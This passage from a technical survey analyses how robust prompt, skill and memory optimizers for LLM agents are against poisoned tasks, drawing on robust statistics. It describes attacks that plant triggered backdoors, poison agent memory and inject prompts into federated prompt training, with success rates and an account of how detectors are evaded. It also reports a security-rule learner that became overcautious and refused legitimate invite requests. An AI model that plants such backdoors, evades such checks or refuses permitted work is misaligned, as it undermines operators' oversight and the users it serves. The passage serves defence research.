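Even for numbers, one half is not a firm limit. If 1.5 + λ in the sample above becomes 1.51 + λ, the bad values are no longer an exact copy of the good ones, and one can construct an equivariant estimator that does not break down. Davies and Gather add that it may be possible to find a small group of good data points close to a straight line even when 99% of the data is noise. Good data does not need to be a majority if something else distinguishes it. For the expenses agent, a written company policy on receipts could distinguish the good data, however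 many claims contradicted the policy.

### Three definitions for learned text

Hampel did not include equivariance in his definition and wrote that "different needs require different definitions." Davies and Gather show how to define breakdown as reaching a set of values one considers bad, although they think one has to judge case by case whether such a definition is sensible. This definition suits text well because it doesn't involve infinite distances.

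Let B be a set of learned texts that count as failures. Optimizers give different results on different runs, so it makes sense to require a failure in at least half of the runs:

ε*(B) = (1/n) · min{k : some k poisoned tasks give Pr(θ ∈ B) ≥ ½}

Here θ is the final learned text, and k of the n tasks are poisoned. There are at least three reasonable choices for B:

- Rule breakdown: the learned text contains a given harmful rule.
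- Accuracy breakdown: clean accuracy falls below a chosen floor.
- Trigger breakdown: the attack success rate on tasks with a trigger reaches a chosen level.

Davies and Gather want a breakdown point to be simple, to reflect what happens in finite samples and to allow useful comparisons. All three definitions are simple enough. The attack studies below give some evidence on whether they reflect what actually happens.

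An optimizer's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of its tasks that an attacker must poison to make it fail. Experiments can only give an upper bound on it, because nobody can try every possible set of poisoned tasks. A successful attack that poisons k of the n tasks proves that the breakdown point is at most k/n, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one may exist.

The other difficulty is choosing the threshold. Davies and Gather describe moving 20 data points one at a time. The median stays near 0 through the ninth move and jumps to about 100 at the tenth, which they accept as a breakdown. They do the same with a rank correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities rise together. It goes from −0.33 to 1 over 14 moves, but its value is reasonable for the data at every step, and they do not accept this as a breakdown. If attack success climbs gradually as an attacker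 adds tasks, the breakdown point depends heavily on the chosen threshold, so reporting the whole curve is better.

### A backdoor that leaves accuracy intact

Lin and colleagues tested an attack called BadEvolve on four optimizers that write skill files: Trace2Skill, SkillGrad, SkillOpt and A-Evolve. (For SkillOpt they cite Rao and Kalluru's paper, not the one by Yang and colleagues.) The three benchmarks covered spreadsheet editing, questions about Wikipedia tables (WikiTQ) and questions about US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA). The agent and the optimizer both ran on the model Kimi-K2.5. In each setting, the attacker added 20 poisoned tasks. Lin and colleagues repeated the optimization three times and tested the resulting skills on 100 new tasks, with and without the trigger.

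In the main experiment, attack success is the share of triggered test tasks on which the agent produces an extra output chosen by the attacker, alongside its normal answer. It averaged 79.6% over the 12 combinations of optimizer and benchmark and ranged from 59.3% to 100%. Clean accuracy was on average only 1.1 percentage points lower than after optimization without poison. The largest drop was 5.9 points, for SkillGrad on spreadsheets, and in a few settings clean accuracy rose slightly. A defender would have little chance of noticing the average drop, because a test on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points when accuracy is around 80%.

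The 20 poisoned tasks were added to small sets of honest tasks, 40 each for spreadsheets and WikiTQ and 50 for OfficeQA. The contamination rate was therefore 33% for the first two and 29% for OfficeQA, about eight or nine times the rate in the expenses example. The attacker also needs a copy of the optimizer to refine the poisoned tasks, but doesn't need the victim's model. When the attacker practiced on a different model, success averaged 84.6% across 12 settings.

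Lin and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned tasks from 1 to 40. They did this with Trace2Skill, using Kimi-K2.5 for WikiTQ and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for spreadsheets. Both benchmarks have 40 honest tasks, which gives these rates:

| Poisoned tasks added | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination rate | 2.4% | 11.1% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% |

Attack success generally rose with the number of poisoned tasks, while clean accuracy stayed close to its normal level at every rate, even when half of all tasks were poisoned. Trigger breakdown therefore occurred in this experiment, but accuracy breakdown did not occur at 50% contamination for any floor moderately below normal accuracy. In the main experiment, which used the same optimizer, model and benchmark (WikiTQ), 20 poisoned tasks were enough for 69% attack success. The 3.6% rate in the expenses example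 lies between the two lowest rates in the table, where the attack was generally weaker.

The gap is even clearer when the attacker wants wrong answers. In another experiment, the hidden rule made the agent answer incorrectly whenever the trigger was present. These are the results for A-Evolve on WikiTQ:

| | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no poisoning | 86.0% | 86.8% |
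| Clean accuracy after poisoning | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy with the trigger | 19.6% | 41.6% |
| Correct answers that became wrong with the trigger | 80.0% | 54.1% |

A company that required 85% accuracy on ordinary tasks would have approved both agents. Its test would have been accurate, since neither agent had a problem on those tasks. Measuring a task's influence can miss a backdoor for the same reason. One could run the optimizer with and without the task and count how many test answers change, but a task that plants a backdoor might change none of them unless the test includes the trigger.

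Rule breakdown has a different problem, which is that a rule in the learned text does not always affect what the agent does. Lin and colleagues split the path from poisoned task to harm into four steps, which amounts to

attack success = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄,

where p₁ is the probability that the optimizer writes the rule into a skill, p₂ that the agent then loads this skill, p₃ that it follows the rule, and p₄ that following it has the intended effect. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In a trial of a simpler attack on A-Evolve, one revision of the poisoned tasks raised p₁ from 40% to 80%, while p₂ fell to zero. The rule appeared in twice as many runs and did no harm in any of them. In a Trace2Skill run, the agent did load the skill with the rule but left out the extra output anyway.

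A harmful rule that the agent does not load today may still become active when someone reorganizes the skills or changes the model. Rule breakdown is also easier for a defender to use, because it only requires reading the learned text. Testing for trigger breakdown requires the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Trigger breakdown is the most informative measure for comparing defenses against known attacks, but in daily use a company has to rely on ordinary accuracy tests and on reading its skill files for odd conditional rules.

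### Why a summary has no fixed weights

A language model that summarizes critiques does not give each one a fixed weight, as averaging would. It may mention a point because many critiques make it or because one critique makes it forcefully, and nothing in the procedure prevents a single critique from determining the whole summary.

BadEvolve provides some evidence that the text of poisoned tasks matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues compared it with an attack that had the same number of poisoned tasks and used the same model to refine them, but received less detailed feedback on why earlier attempts had failed. The resulting poisoned tasks differed only in their text, but this attack averaged 27.8% success, compared with 79.6% for BadEvolve.

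*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of poisoning in which every case can be correct. The agents keep a memory of past cases and periodically condense it into general lessons. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual cases, each with a solution that is correct for that case but would fail on most others. The agent may then turn the exception into a rule. In one example, an agent learned to check the weather before every travel booking, which is sensible for a beach holiday, but it also did so for an indoor business meeting.

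They added ten such cases for each subject and tested the agents on 350 math problems from GSM8K and 350 medical exam questions. The simple agent ran on GPT-4o, and the other, an open-source agent system called OpenClaw, ran on GPT-5.4.

| Agent and subject | No memory | Normal learning | Ten poisoned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, math | 82.6% | 91.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
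| GPT-5.4, math | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |

In all four settings, the poisoned agent did worse than one with no memory, so the company would have been better off without learning. Accuracy breakdown works well here because the attack has no trigger and the damage shows up on ordinary questions.

GPT-5.4 lost more than GPT-4o in math and less in medicine, but the two models ran in different agent systems, so this comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. Wang and colleagues also tested five models under the same conditions. In math, the share of questions that the agent got wrong only because of the attack was 31% for the small model GPT-4o mini and between 53% and 60% for the four larger ones. The larger models also picked up the intended rule more often. A model that is better at extracting lessons is probably also better at extracting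 bad ones, so one can't count on more capable models to solve this problem.

Attack success depended heavily on the wording of the cases. Wang and colleagues tested a bare version of the cases, a version with solutions and the full version. In math, the attack success rates were 8.9%, 14.6% and 59.1%, respectively. The change of wording multiplied the effect by more than six, which could not happen if every case had a fixed weight.

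They offer a simple model of why this happens. Candidate rules compete, and the agent adopts rule r with probability

P(r) = exp(β · Score(r)) / Σ exp(β · Score(r′)),

where the sum covers all candidate rules and β controls how strongly the best score dominates. The score adds up several terms. One is support, meaning how well the rule works on the cases in front of the agent. Others reflect how important the rule seems, whether the agent wrote it itself and how complicated it is. If support is a success rate, it lies between 0 and 1. A rule that works on all 55 expense claims can then gain at most one point over a rule that works on none, and if the second rule seems important enough, it wins anyway. Wang and colleagues did not measure the terms, so the formula illustrates the problem but cannot predict how many cases an attacker needs.

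The share of poisoned cases does matter to some extent. When Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary cases with the poisoned ones, a low share of poisoned cases had only a marginal effect, and the attack was strongest when there were no ordinary cases. They do not report the share in the main experiment, so the ten cases cannot be converted into a contamination rate. The marginal effect at low shares is somewhat reassuring if the expenses agent reads all 55 claims together, but much less so if it updates its memory after each customer's session, since an attacker's session may contain only poisoned cases.

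Having the agent search for more varied examples before writing a rule also helped, reducing attack success in math from 59.1% to 37.4%. A debate between several agents about the proposed lesson reduced it to 28.9%. With either method, the attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of the questions.

Wang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often against agents that condense cases into lessons than against agents that simply read the stored cases. The success rates were 59.1% and 47.1% in math, and 52.0% and 34.3% in medicine. A summary keeps the advice but removes the details that made the solution right for one case. The 47.1% rate is also a reason for caution about rule breakdown, because those agents had no harmful rule in memory and the attack still worked almost half the time.

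### Limits on the size of an edit

Engineers who train neural networks have a simple way to limit influence, called gradient clipping. They choose a maximum length C and shrink every longer gradient g to that length:

g′ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

If an optimizer clips each example's gradient to a norm of at most C and averages m of them, replacing one example can move the average by at most 2C/m. With C = 1 and m = 55, two poisoned examples can move it by at most about 0.07, whatever they contain. This bound applies to a single step, and the shifts can add up over many steps.

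A cap on edits per round, like the edit budget of Yang and colleagues, limits the number of edits but, unlike clipping, does not limit what each edit does. Suppose the expenses optimizer processes its 11 groups in turn and may add one sentence after each. The learned text stays short enough for a person to check, and the two poisoned claims can directly cause at most two new sentences. But one of those sentences could be "Waive the receipt check for this supplier." A tighter cap would not exclude it, and might leave fewer honest instructions next to it.

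An optimizer without a cap can give a single task a surprising amount of space in the prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompt of an agent that solves difficult command-line tasks. None of the data was poisoned. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after optimization on 12 tasks, and to 195 after a second round with 10 more, an average of almost nine added lines per task.

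Much of the new text was lessons for particular tasks. After the first round, the prompt contained three sections that each named one task and gave details such as exact file paths and error messages. The second round kept these and added two more. An average would have given each of the 12 tasks a weight of one twelfth, but after the first round nine of them had no section at all. If one of the three tasks with a section had been poisoned, its lesson would presumably have gone into the prompt too.

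The longer prompt also seems to have generalized poorly. After the first round, the agent solved 17 of 24 attempts at the tasks it had learned from, up from 15. On all 22 tasks, before it had learned from the new ones, it succeeded 54.5% of the time, slightly below the original agent's 56.8%. The difference is one attempt out of 44, so it is weak evidence of harm. The prompt itself is better evidence, because it shows directly that an individual task can lead to its own instructions in the prompt. The paper comes from RELAI, a company whose own optimizer did best in the comparison.

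A cap would probably have prevented much of this growth, and it may be worth having for that reason alone. But limiting what an edit can do requires restricting its content. Davies and Gather note that an estimator can reach a breakdown point of 1 if the range of possible values is known in advance, because its estimates can then be kept within that range. An optimizer could work in a similar way if it could only choose between approved instructions, but it would never learn anything its designers had not thought of. For a few critical actions, a company can put the limit outside the learned text. If the payment software rejects every claim without a receipt, a poisoned task can still change what the agent recommends, but it cannot make the company pay a claim that has no receipt.

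## Discarding suspicious critiques

A hard limit in the payment software does not remove the poisoned critiques. A defense can also try to remove them before the optimizer combines the batch. For numbers, the trimmed mean does much of this without identifying the bad values. A filter for text has to judge what a critique means, and the filters that researchers have tested miss many poisoned critiques.

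### How trimming protects an average

In distributed training, m workers each compute a gradient from their own data and send it to a server. A gradient has d coordinates, one for each weight in the network. To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the m values for each coordinate, drops the b lowest and the b highest, and averages the remaining m − 2b.

Suppose at most b workers are malicious and a bad value survives the trimming. The server has dropped b values at least as high as that one. Since the survivor is itself bad, at most b − 1 of the dropped values can be bad, so at least one is honest. The same argument applies at the low end. Every surviving bad value therefore lies between two honest ones and can shift the average only within the range of honest values.

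This holds for each coordinate separately, so a malicious worker can push every coordinate slightly in a harmful direction without standing out in any of them, and the small shifts add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) quantifies this effect ("Byzantine" workers may send anything at all). If we assume only that the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the error of the trimmed mean can be of order σ√(εd), while better estimators reach σ√ε. The two differ by a factor of √d, which is 32 for 1,024 coordinates. Trimming therefore has a weakness even in the setting it was designed for, and it gets worse as the vectors get longer.

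### What to sort when the data is text

Trimming critiques requires a way to sort them. A designer could sort them by the distance between their embeddings (vectors computed so that similar texts lie close together), a detector's suspicion score, or the past record of whoever submitted the task.

Embeddings look like the natural choice, since they turn text back into vectors. But consider two invented critiques of the expenses agent:

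- "Reject claims from Harlow Catering that come without a receipt."
- "Approve claims from Harlow Catering that come without a receipt."

The simplest embedding counts words. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical word counts and 0 for texts with no words in common. These critiques share nine of their ten words, so their similarity is 0.90. An honest paraphrase of the first one, "Send back any Harlow Catering bill if no receipt is attached," shares only three words with either of them, so its similarity to each is 0.29. A filter that dropped the critique farthest from the rest would discard the paraphrase and keep the instruction to approve.

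Changing one word to reverse a sentence's meaning leaves the topic, the supplier and most of the wording the same. An embedding model that groups texts by topic will therefore tend to place the two versions close together, even though modern models are much better at recognizing paraphrases.

The argument for trimming gradients does not apply to critiques. The server averages the gradients themselves, so a bad one that lies between two honest ones does little harm. But the optimizer acts on a critique's words and never uses its embedding, so a bad critique can recommend the opposite of two honest ones even when its embedding lies between theirs.

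### Four detectors against one malicious participant

A detector classifies each text by whether it looks like an attack. *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough test of this approach on merged prompts. In its test of FedTextGrad, one of the three participants was malicious. This participant could send the server any prompt, and it used prompt optimization to make its contribution harmful, durable and hard to detect. Training ran for three rounds, with four local updates per round, and the server merged the prompts by summarizing them. Three of the five benchmarks covered competition mathematics, one covered logic, and one, PubMedQA, covered biomedical research.

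The detectors were PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta; Attention Tracker, which monitors a model's internal activity; DataSentinel, combined with a tool that tries to cut out the injected part; and a language model that simply answers whether a prompt is safe. These are the accuracies on PubMedQA, in percent:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71 | 72 | 81 |
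| Attack, no defense | 51 | 17 | 18 |
| PromptGuard | 51 | 28 | 74 |
| Attention Tracker | 57 | 39 | 68 |
| DataSentinel | 64 | 43 | 57 |
| Language model as detector | 62 | 40 | 71 |
| APAgg | 72 | 47 | 76 |

After the attack, Gemini gave wrong answers to 89% of the questions it had answered correctly with the original prompt. On this benchmark, every detector helped at least one of the three models, but none restored any of them to its normal accuracy.

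On the other benchmarks, filtering sometimes left accuracy lower than it was under attack with no filter. DataSentinel lowered Qwen's accuracy on one mathematics set from 42% under attack to 20%, and Gemini's on another from 44% to 27%. Accuracy was lower with a detector than without one in at least 16 of the 60 combinations of detector, model and benchmark. Some of these differences are a single percentage point, and the results have no error bars, but six are ten points or more.

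A likely cause is that the detectors removed honest prompts. With one malicious participant in three, ε is 33%. If the filter drops one honest prompt and misses the malicious one, ε rises to 50%, and if it drops both honest prompts, only the attacker's prompt remains. The effect would be much milder for the expenses agent, where dropping five honest critiques out of 55 raises ε from 3.6% to 4%.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that one bad participant in three is a severe test. They also tried one in 15, with GPT-4o mini on PubMedQA, and the attack was weaker but still lowered accuracy.

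Their own defense, APAgg (Anchored Purification Aggregation), combines detection with revision. The server first runs a detector and replaces any flagged prompt with the current shared prompt. It then merges the prompts, but uses the merged text only as evidence for revising the shared prompt. A language model revises a copy of the current shared prompt in several steps. At each step, a critic compares the draft with the original task description and the merged text, and asks the model to add anything useful and remove anything unrelated to the task. No participant can edit the task description, so it gives the server a fixed reference.

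APAgg fully restored GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA to 72%, but Gemini reached only 47%, 25 points below normal. The defense also depended on the attacker not knowing about it. When Liao and colleagues let the attacker optimize against the purification step, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72% to 49%, slightly below the 51% without any defense. On the other four benchmarks, the adapted attack lowered accuracy by one to six points.

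### Poison in which every record is genuine

Liao and colleagues suspect that the detectors failed because they examine each prompt on its own. Any detector that scores records one at a time has this limit, because it gives identical records identical scores. If a poisoned record could just as well have come from an honest customer, no threshold will separate it from an honest one. The harm then comes from which records the attacker chose, or from what the optimizer learns from them.

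In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built an attack on this principle. They first tried two older attacks, whose records showed the harmful behavior openly. The optimizers rejected 24 of 36 attempts, learned only part of the behavior in nine, and learned all of it in three, so reading records one by one evidently does catch crude attacks.

In their own attack, each record was a real run in which the agent had solved the task and passed verification. The attacker could not change the agent's actions, its output or the verdict. It could only choose which successful runs the optimizer learned from and attach notes to them. All the chosen runs contained a behavior that was right for those tasks but wrong for many others. (The cases in *OEP*, each correct in itself, exploited the same weakness.) The optimizer turned the behavior into a general rule. With Trace2Skill and 15 records,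 accuracy fell as follows:

| Benchmark | Ordinary successful runs | Chosen runs |
|---|---|---|
| HANS (does one sentence follow from another?) | 92.0% | 13.0% |
| PAWS (do two sentences mean the same?) | 78.6% | 3.8% |
| DS1000 (writing data-analysis code) | 53.6% | 36.0% |

PAWS questions have two answers, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. An accuracy of 3.8% means that the agent was applying a wrong rule very consistently. However, the attacker appears to have chosen all 15 records behind each skill, which is far more control than controlling two claims in 55. When the attacker chose only five records, accuracy on PAWS was still 64.3%.

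The attack depended heavily on the attached notes, which credited the behavior with the success. With a different optimizer, AutoSkill, the full attack reduced accuracy on HANS to 24%, compared with 96% when the notes were removed. On PAWS the figures were 57.6% and 90.5%, though on the coding tasks removing the notes made almost no difference. An optimizer that discards contributors' commentary and lets its own critic explain each success would therefore have avoided much of the damage. This goes further than highlighting, which leaves the commentary in place.

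In another case, the record was genuine and also important to keep. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defense that learns security rules from attacks on an agent. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, and the agent obeyed it by adding an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly identified this as an attack, but the rule it wrote was often too broad, treating membership changes in general as dangerous.

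After this one episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to invite or add people, compared with 50 of 50 without the episode. All ten runs were affected. A second batch of ten runs gave a completion rate of 52% instead of 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unrelated tasks still succeeded every time, and the defense blocked the original attack in all 60 further attempts.

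If a filter keeps the episode, SED may learn an excessive rule, but if the filter drops it, SED learns nothing about a real attack. When Noor and Jiang planted false reports of harm in ten cases, SED's judge rejected all ten. Its accuracy about individual episodes did not help, because the error came afterwards, when a model generalized from a true episode.

Working on the rule instead of the record helped. In one version, the model that writes the rules also received a similar but harmless episode, which raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 82%. In another, a program checked each new rule for breadth, partly by testing it on eight invented legitimate requests, and had the model narrow any rule that was too broad. This raised success to 88%. With a different agent model, the harmless episode helped more than the check, raising success from 44% to 72%, compared with 60% for the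 check. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when the rule was correctly worded, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

This attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not, so SED had no episode to learn from. However, Noor and Jiang observed that SED's judge occasionally mistook legitimate actions for attacks, so an overly strict rule can arise without an attacker.

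### The cost of dropping honest critiques

The trimmed mean always discards honest data, since it drops 2b values whether or not any are bad. This does little harm when the data are numbers, because if the honest values are roughly symmetric, those dropped at the top and bottom balance out and the average stays almost the same.

Critiques don't balance in this way. For example, the critiques from the two honest claims teach the agent to ask for a receipt. If the optimizer dropped five of the 55 critiques at random, it would lose both of these with a probability of (5/55) · (4/54), or about 0.7%. If it dropped the five most unusual critiques, it would probably lose both every time, because what makes them valuable also makes them unusual. Poisoned critiques that support each other might look more typical than either.

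Liao and colleagues saw something similar when they tested APAgg against an older and weaker attack. With GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems from an online forum, the attack did no visible damage. Accuracy was 49% under attack, compared with 45% in ordinary training. Switching on APAgg lowered it by 32 points, to 17%. They think the purification step removed useful instructions for writing proofs.

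### When the plain average does better

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a surprising result for a numerical version of this problem. It considers malicious workers who put false labels on their data but otherwise follow the training procedure, so they compute their gradients correctly from bad labels.

Let ḡ be the average of the honest gradients and p̄ the average of the poisoned ones, with a share ε of workers poisoned. The plain mean of all gradients is

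(1 − ε)ḡ + εp̄ = ḡ + ε(p̄ − ḡ).

If every poisoned gradient lies within distance A of ḡ, the plain mean is off by at most εA. The squared error remaining after long training is then of order ε²A².

The error of robust methods depends on how much the honest workers differ from one another. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and ḡ. The trimmed mean has a remaining error of order ε²ξ²/(1 − 2ε)², where the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1 but 25 at ε = 0.4. When the workers' data varies widely, A and ξ are of similar size, and the plain mean has the advantage. Peng and colleagues also proved that in this case no method can achieve a lower order of error than the plain mean without knowing which workers are malicious.

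One experiment used ten workers, one of which systematically mislabeled images. When every worker had a random mix of handwritten digits and trained a simple classifier, the plain mean was clearly the worst method. When each worker had only one digit, the mean was the best. The same held for small neural networks and for a set of color photographs. This happens because, if only one worker has sevens, its gradient looks like an outlier, and a robust method suppresses the only source of information about sevens.

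The argument for keeping all critiques applies only in part to an optimizer. Its tasks are often similarly varied, and someone who submits a poisoned expense claim also follows the procedure, in that the company's own critic writes the critique.

Peng and colleagues could prove that the bound A is finite for a standard classifier because only the label is false. The image is genuine, and its size limits how far the gradient can move. That proof does not carry over to crafted tasks, where the attacker writes the text as well as the answer. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on networks without a central server, states explicitly that the condition fails when attackers can alter their data at will.

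Even a finite A would not be enough, because the result also needs the factor ε, which comes from averaging. Experiments by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, show how poorly this factor describes text. They attacked SkillClaw, a system that builds shared skills from the sessions of many users, and counted how often the attacker's rule appeared in the new skill. The records contained harmless stand-ins for the harmful actions, and nobody executed them. In batches of 30 records, the results with one model were:

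| Poisoned records | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Rule appears in the skill | 5 of 25 runs | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A second record made the rule four times as likely to appear, more than the doubling expected if its presence were proportional to ε. Three records in 30 succeeded in 546 of 600 runs across six models and four kinds of harmful rule, whereas a proportional effect would have reached only 10% strength. The success rate was lower with Trace2Skill, at 369 of 600. It also depends heavily on the setup, since Zhang and colleagues had no complete success with the same attack in 18 attempts.

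Free-text critiques therefore don't meet the bounded-disturbance condition, so the case for plain aggregation under attack fails. The condition might hold if the critic could only fill in a form, such as one that rates ten fixed instructions from 1 to 5. The advice to leave the data alone looks sounder for honest mistakes, because varied tasks make good critiques look odd and wrong reference answers did little damage in Melcer and colleagues' experiments.

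In the later paper by Peng and colleagues, each member of a network combines only its neighbors' updates. The error of robust methods then depends on the largest share of bad neighbors that any honest member has, while the error of a suitably weighted mean depends on the share of bad members in the whole network. Small groups pose a similar risk for the expenses agent, because one bad critique is a larger share of an affected group of five than of the full set of claims. To be sure of removing that critique by trimming both ends, the optimizer would have to discard two of the five.

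### Checking where a lesson came from

The remaining way to sort critiques is by source. An attacker controls every word of a poisoned task, but has less control over which account submitted it, how old the account is and whether unrelated customers report the same thing. Careful wording cannot mislead a filter that uses these facts.

Chen and colleagues tested a gate for this in a small pilot. A new rule could enter the shared skill only if its supporting records came from at least three users in three separate clusters. The gate also rejected a rule if one source supplied most of its support, and it counted near-identical wording against the rule. All 25 poisoned rules in the test came from a single cluster, and the gate blocked them all. It accepted the one honest rule they tried, which was supported by five sessions from varied sources.

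One honest example gives very little evidence of how many good rules such a gate would reject. The pilot also assumed that the links between rules and their supporting records are available. In practice, the optimizer has to store those links from the start. Recording only that a skill came from the company's own optimizer isn't enough, because that would be true of a poisoned skill too. Chen and colleagues point out that authentic origin doesn't prove that content is trustworthy.

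The three-user requirement would protect the expenses agent well as long as the agent's record-keeping was accurate. Two poisoned claims can come from at most two accounts, so no rule based only on them could pass, and an attacker would need a third claim from a third account that looked independent. Fake accounts are easy to create on an open website but much harder to create where every customer has a signed contract, so the value of the requirement depends on how the company checks identities. A customer's past record offers less protection than it seems to, since an attacker can submit ordinary claims for months before sending a poisoned one.

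The gate would also block the honest lesson about missing receipts, which only two claims support. Requiring a third user stops both the attacker and the two honest customers, and no threshold would stop only the attacker. The company can keep the lesson by having a person review rules with too little support. That would probably take a few minutes for 55 claims, but it would be a lot of work for a system that learns from thousands of tasks a day.

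## Medians and votes over critiques

Requiring at least three users to support a new rule is a simple vote. A vote or a median only has to find what most critiques agree on, so it doesn't need to identify the bad ones as a filter does. Both methods work very well for numbers. With text, someone first has to decide whether two critiques agree, and an attacker can influence that decision.

### Medians for vectors

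A list of numbers has one median, but there are several ways to extend the idea to vectors. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the n data points:

GM = argmin_z Σᵢ ‖z − xᵢ‖

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed another method, Krum, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Krum always returns one of the data points. If at most f of the n points are bad, each point gets the score

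sᵢ = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 points closest to xᵢ. The point with the lowest score wins. Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) notes, so with 55 points it allows for up to 26 bad ones.

In an invented example, five graders score the same answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for completeness. The four honest graders differ in strictness, but each gives the same score for both: (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 5). The fifth grader gives (1, 5). Neither number is unusual by itself, since one honest grader also gave a 1 for correctness and another gave a 5 for completeness, but the combination is odd because no honest grader gave two different scores.

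| Method | Correctness | Completeness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest graders | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean of all five | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Geometric median | 2.65 | 3.35 | 0.7 |
| Krum (two points tie) | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 | 0 |

The coordinate-wise median does worst because it handles each column separately and can't detect the odd combination. The geometric median is barely better than the mean here, but if the bad point moves further out in the same direction, to (−97, 103), the mean jumps to (−17, 23) while the geometric median stays where it is. Every data point pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, however far away it is, and the median lies where the pulls cancel. Bad points that make up less than half of the data can't outweigh the others, so they can't drag it arbitrarily far.

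Krum and the geometric median both have proofs that training converges. According to *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), these proofs assume that honest workers' updates differ little from one another compared with the length of the average update.

### The critique closest to all the others

The most direct textual version of a median returns the critique with the smallest total distance to the others. This is a problem because honest critiques often do not agree closely, since they concern different tasks.

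Suppose the 53 honest critiques of the expenses agent all concern different problems, so any two are at distance 1. The two poisoned critiques are identical, and each is at distance 1 from every honest one. An honest critique has a total distance of 54 to the others, while a poisoned one has a total of 53 and is selected. Krum makes the same choice. With f = 2, it adds up the 51 smallest squared distances, which gives 51 for an honest critique and 50 for a poisoned one. Two poisoned critiques in 55 are therefore enough to control the selection, even though Krum can in principle allow for 26.

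*Fall of Empires* (2019) proves a similar result for gradients. If the honest gradients are far enough apart, Krum can select one of a group of identical bad gradients that point in the opposite direction to the honest average. The attacker in the proof knows all the honest gradients, but the expenses example requires only two critiques with the same message.

Returning a single critique would be a poor design even without an attacker, since the optimizer would learn one lesson and discard the rest. It also fails when every critique is partly bad. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no method that returns one of its inputs whole can be safe if an attacker can corrupt different coordinates of different inputs. For text, this could happen if every critic reads a document that an outsider controls and each critique picks up one bad sentence from it. Voting on individual rules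 can still work in this case, provided each bad rule appears in only a few critiques.

Krum compares every pair of inputs, so its work grows with the square of n, as *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) points out. For 55 critiques, that means 1,485 pairs. Comparing that many pairs of vectors takes little computation, but having a language model judge each pair takes a lot.

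### Clusters of similar critiques

An optimizer can keep more than one lesson by sorting critiques into clusters and summarizing each cluster. *MAPGD* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with critiques from four agents that specialize in the prompt's instructions, examples, format and style. A clustering algorithm groups critiques whose embeddings point in similar directions, and a language model then merges each cluster into one critique. The model's instructions include a weight for each agent, based on how much that agent's earlier suggestions improved validation scores. Because the weights appear only in these instructions, the merged text may not reflect them.

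Clustering alone raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.82 to 0.85 for detecting jailbreak attempts and from 0.62 to 0.63 for detecting false political statements. Adding the weights raised them to 0.88 and 0.65. These are averages over three runs with 150 test examples, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. None of the critiques were poisoned.

MAPGD treats two critiques as conflicting whenever the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.3, but low similarity mostly means that they concern different things. In the case that Han and colleagues describe in detail, one agent's critique was that the prompt did not explain what "Yes" and "No" meant, and another's was that the examples should be more varied. Their similarity was 0.13, so MAPGD recorded a conflict, although a prompt could easily follow both. The "approve" and "reject" critiques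 about Harlow Catering really are incompatible, but they would probably land in the same cluster.

A small cluster in MAPGD can still contribute to the new prompt, so the clusters are not votes either. A designer could turn them into votes by dropping every cluster with too few members. In the same case, one of the three clusters came from a single agent and concerned how strictly to treat absolute claims. A rule requiring two agents would have removed it, although it was honest.

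### When do two critiques say the same thing?

The clearest kind of vote counts how many critiques propose a given rule r:

votes(r) = number of critiques that propose r

The optimizer keeps a rule r if votes(r), the number of critiques that propose it, reaches a threshold t. If an attacker controls at most k critiques, a rule that only the attacker supports gets at most k votes, so setting t = k + 1 excludes it. This works only if the votes are counted correctly, which requires deciding which critiques propose the same rule.

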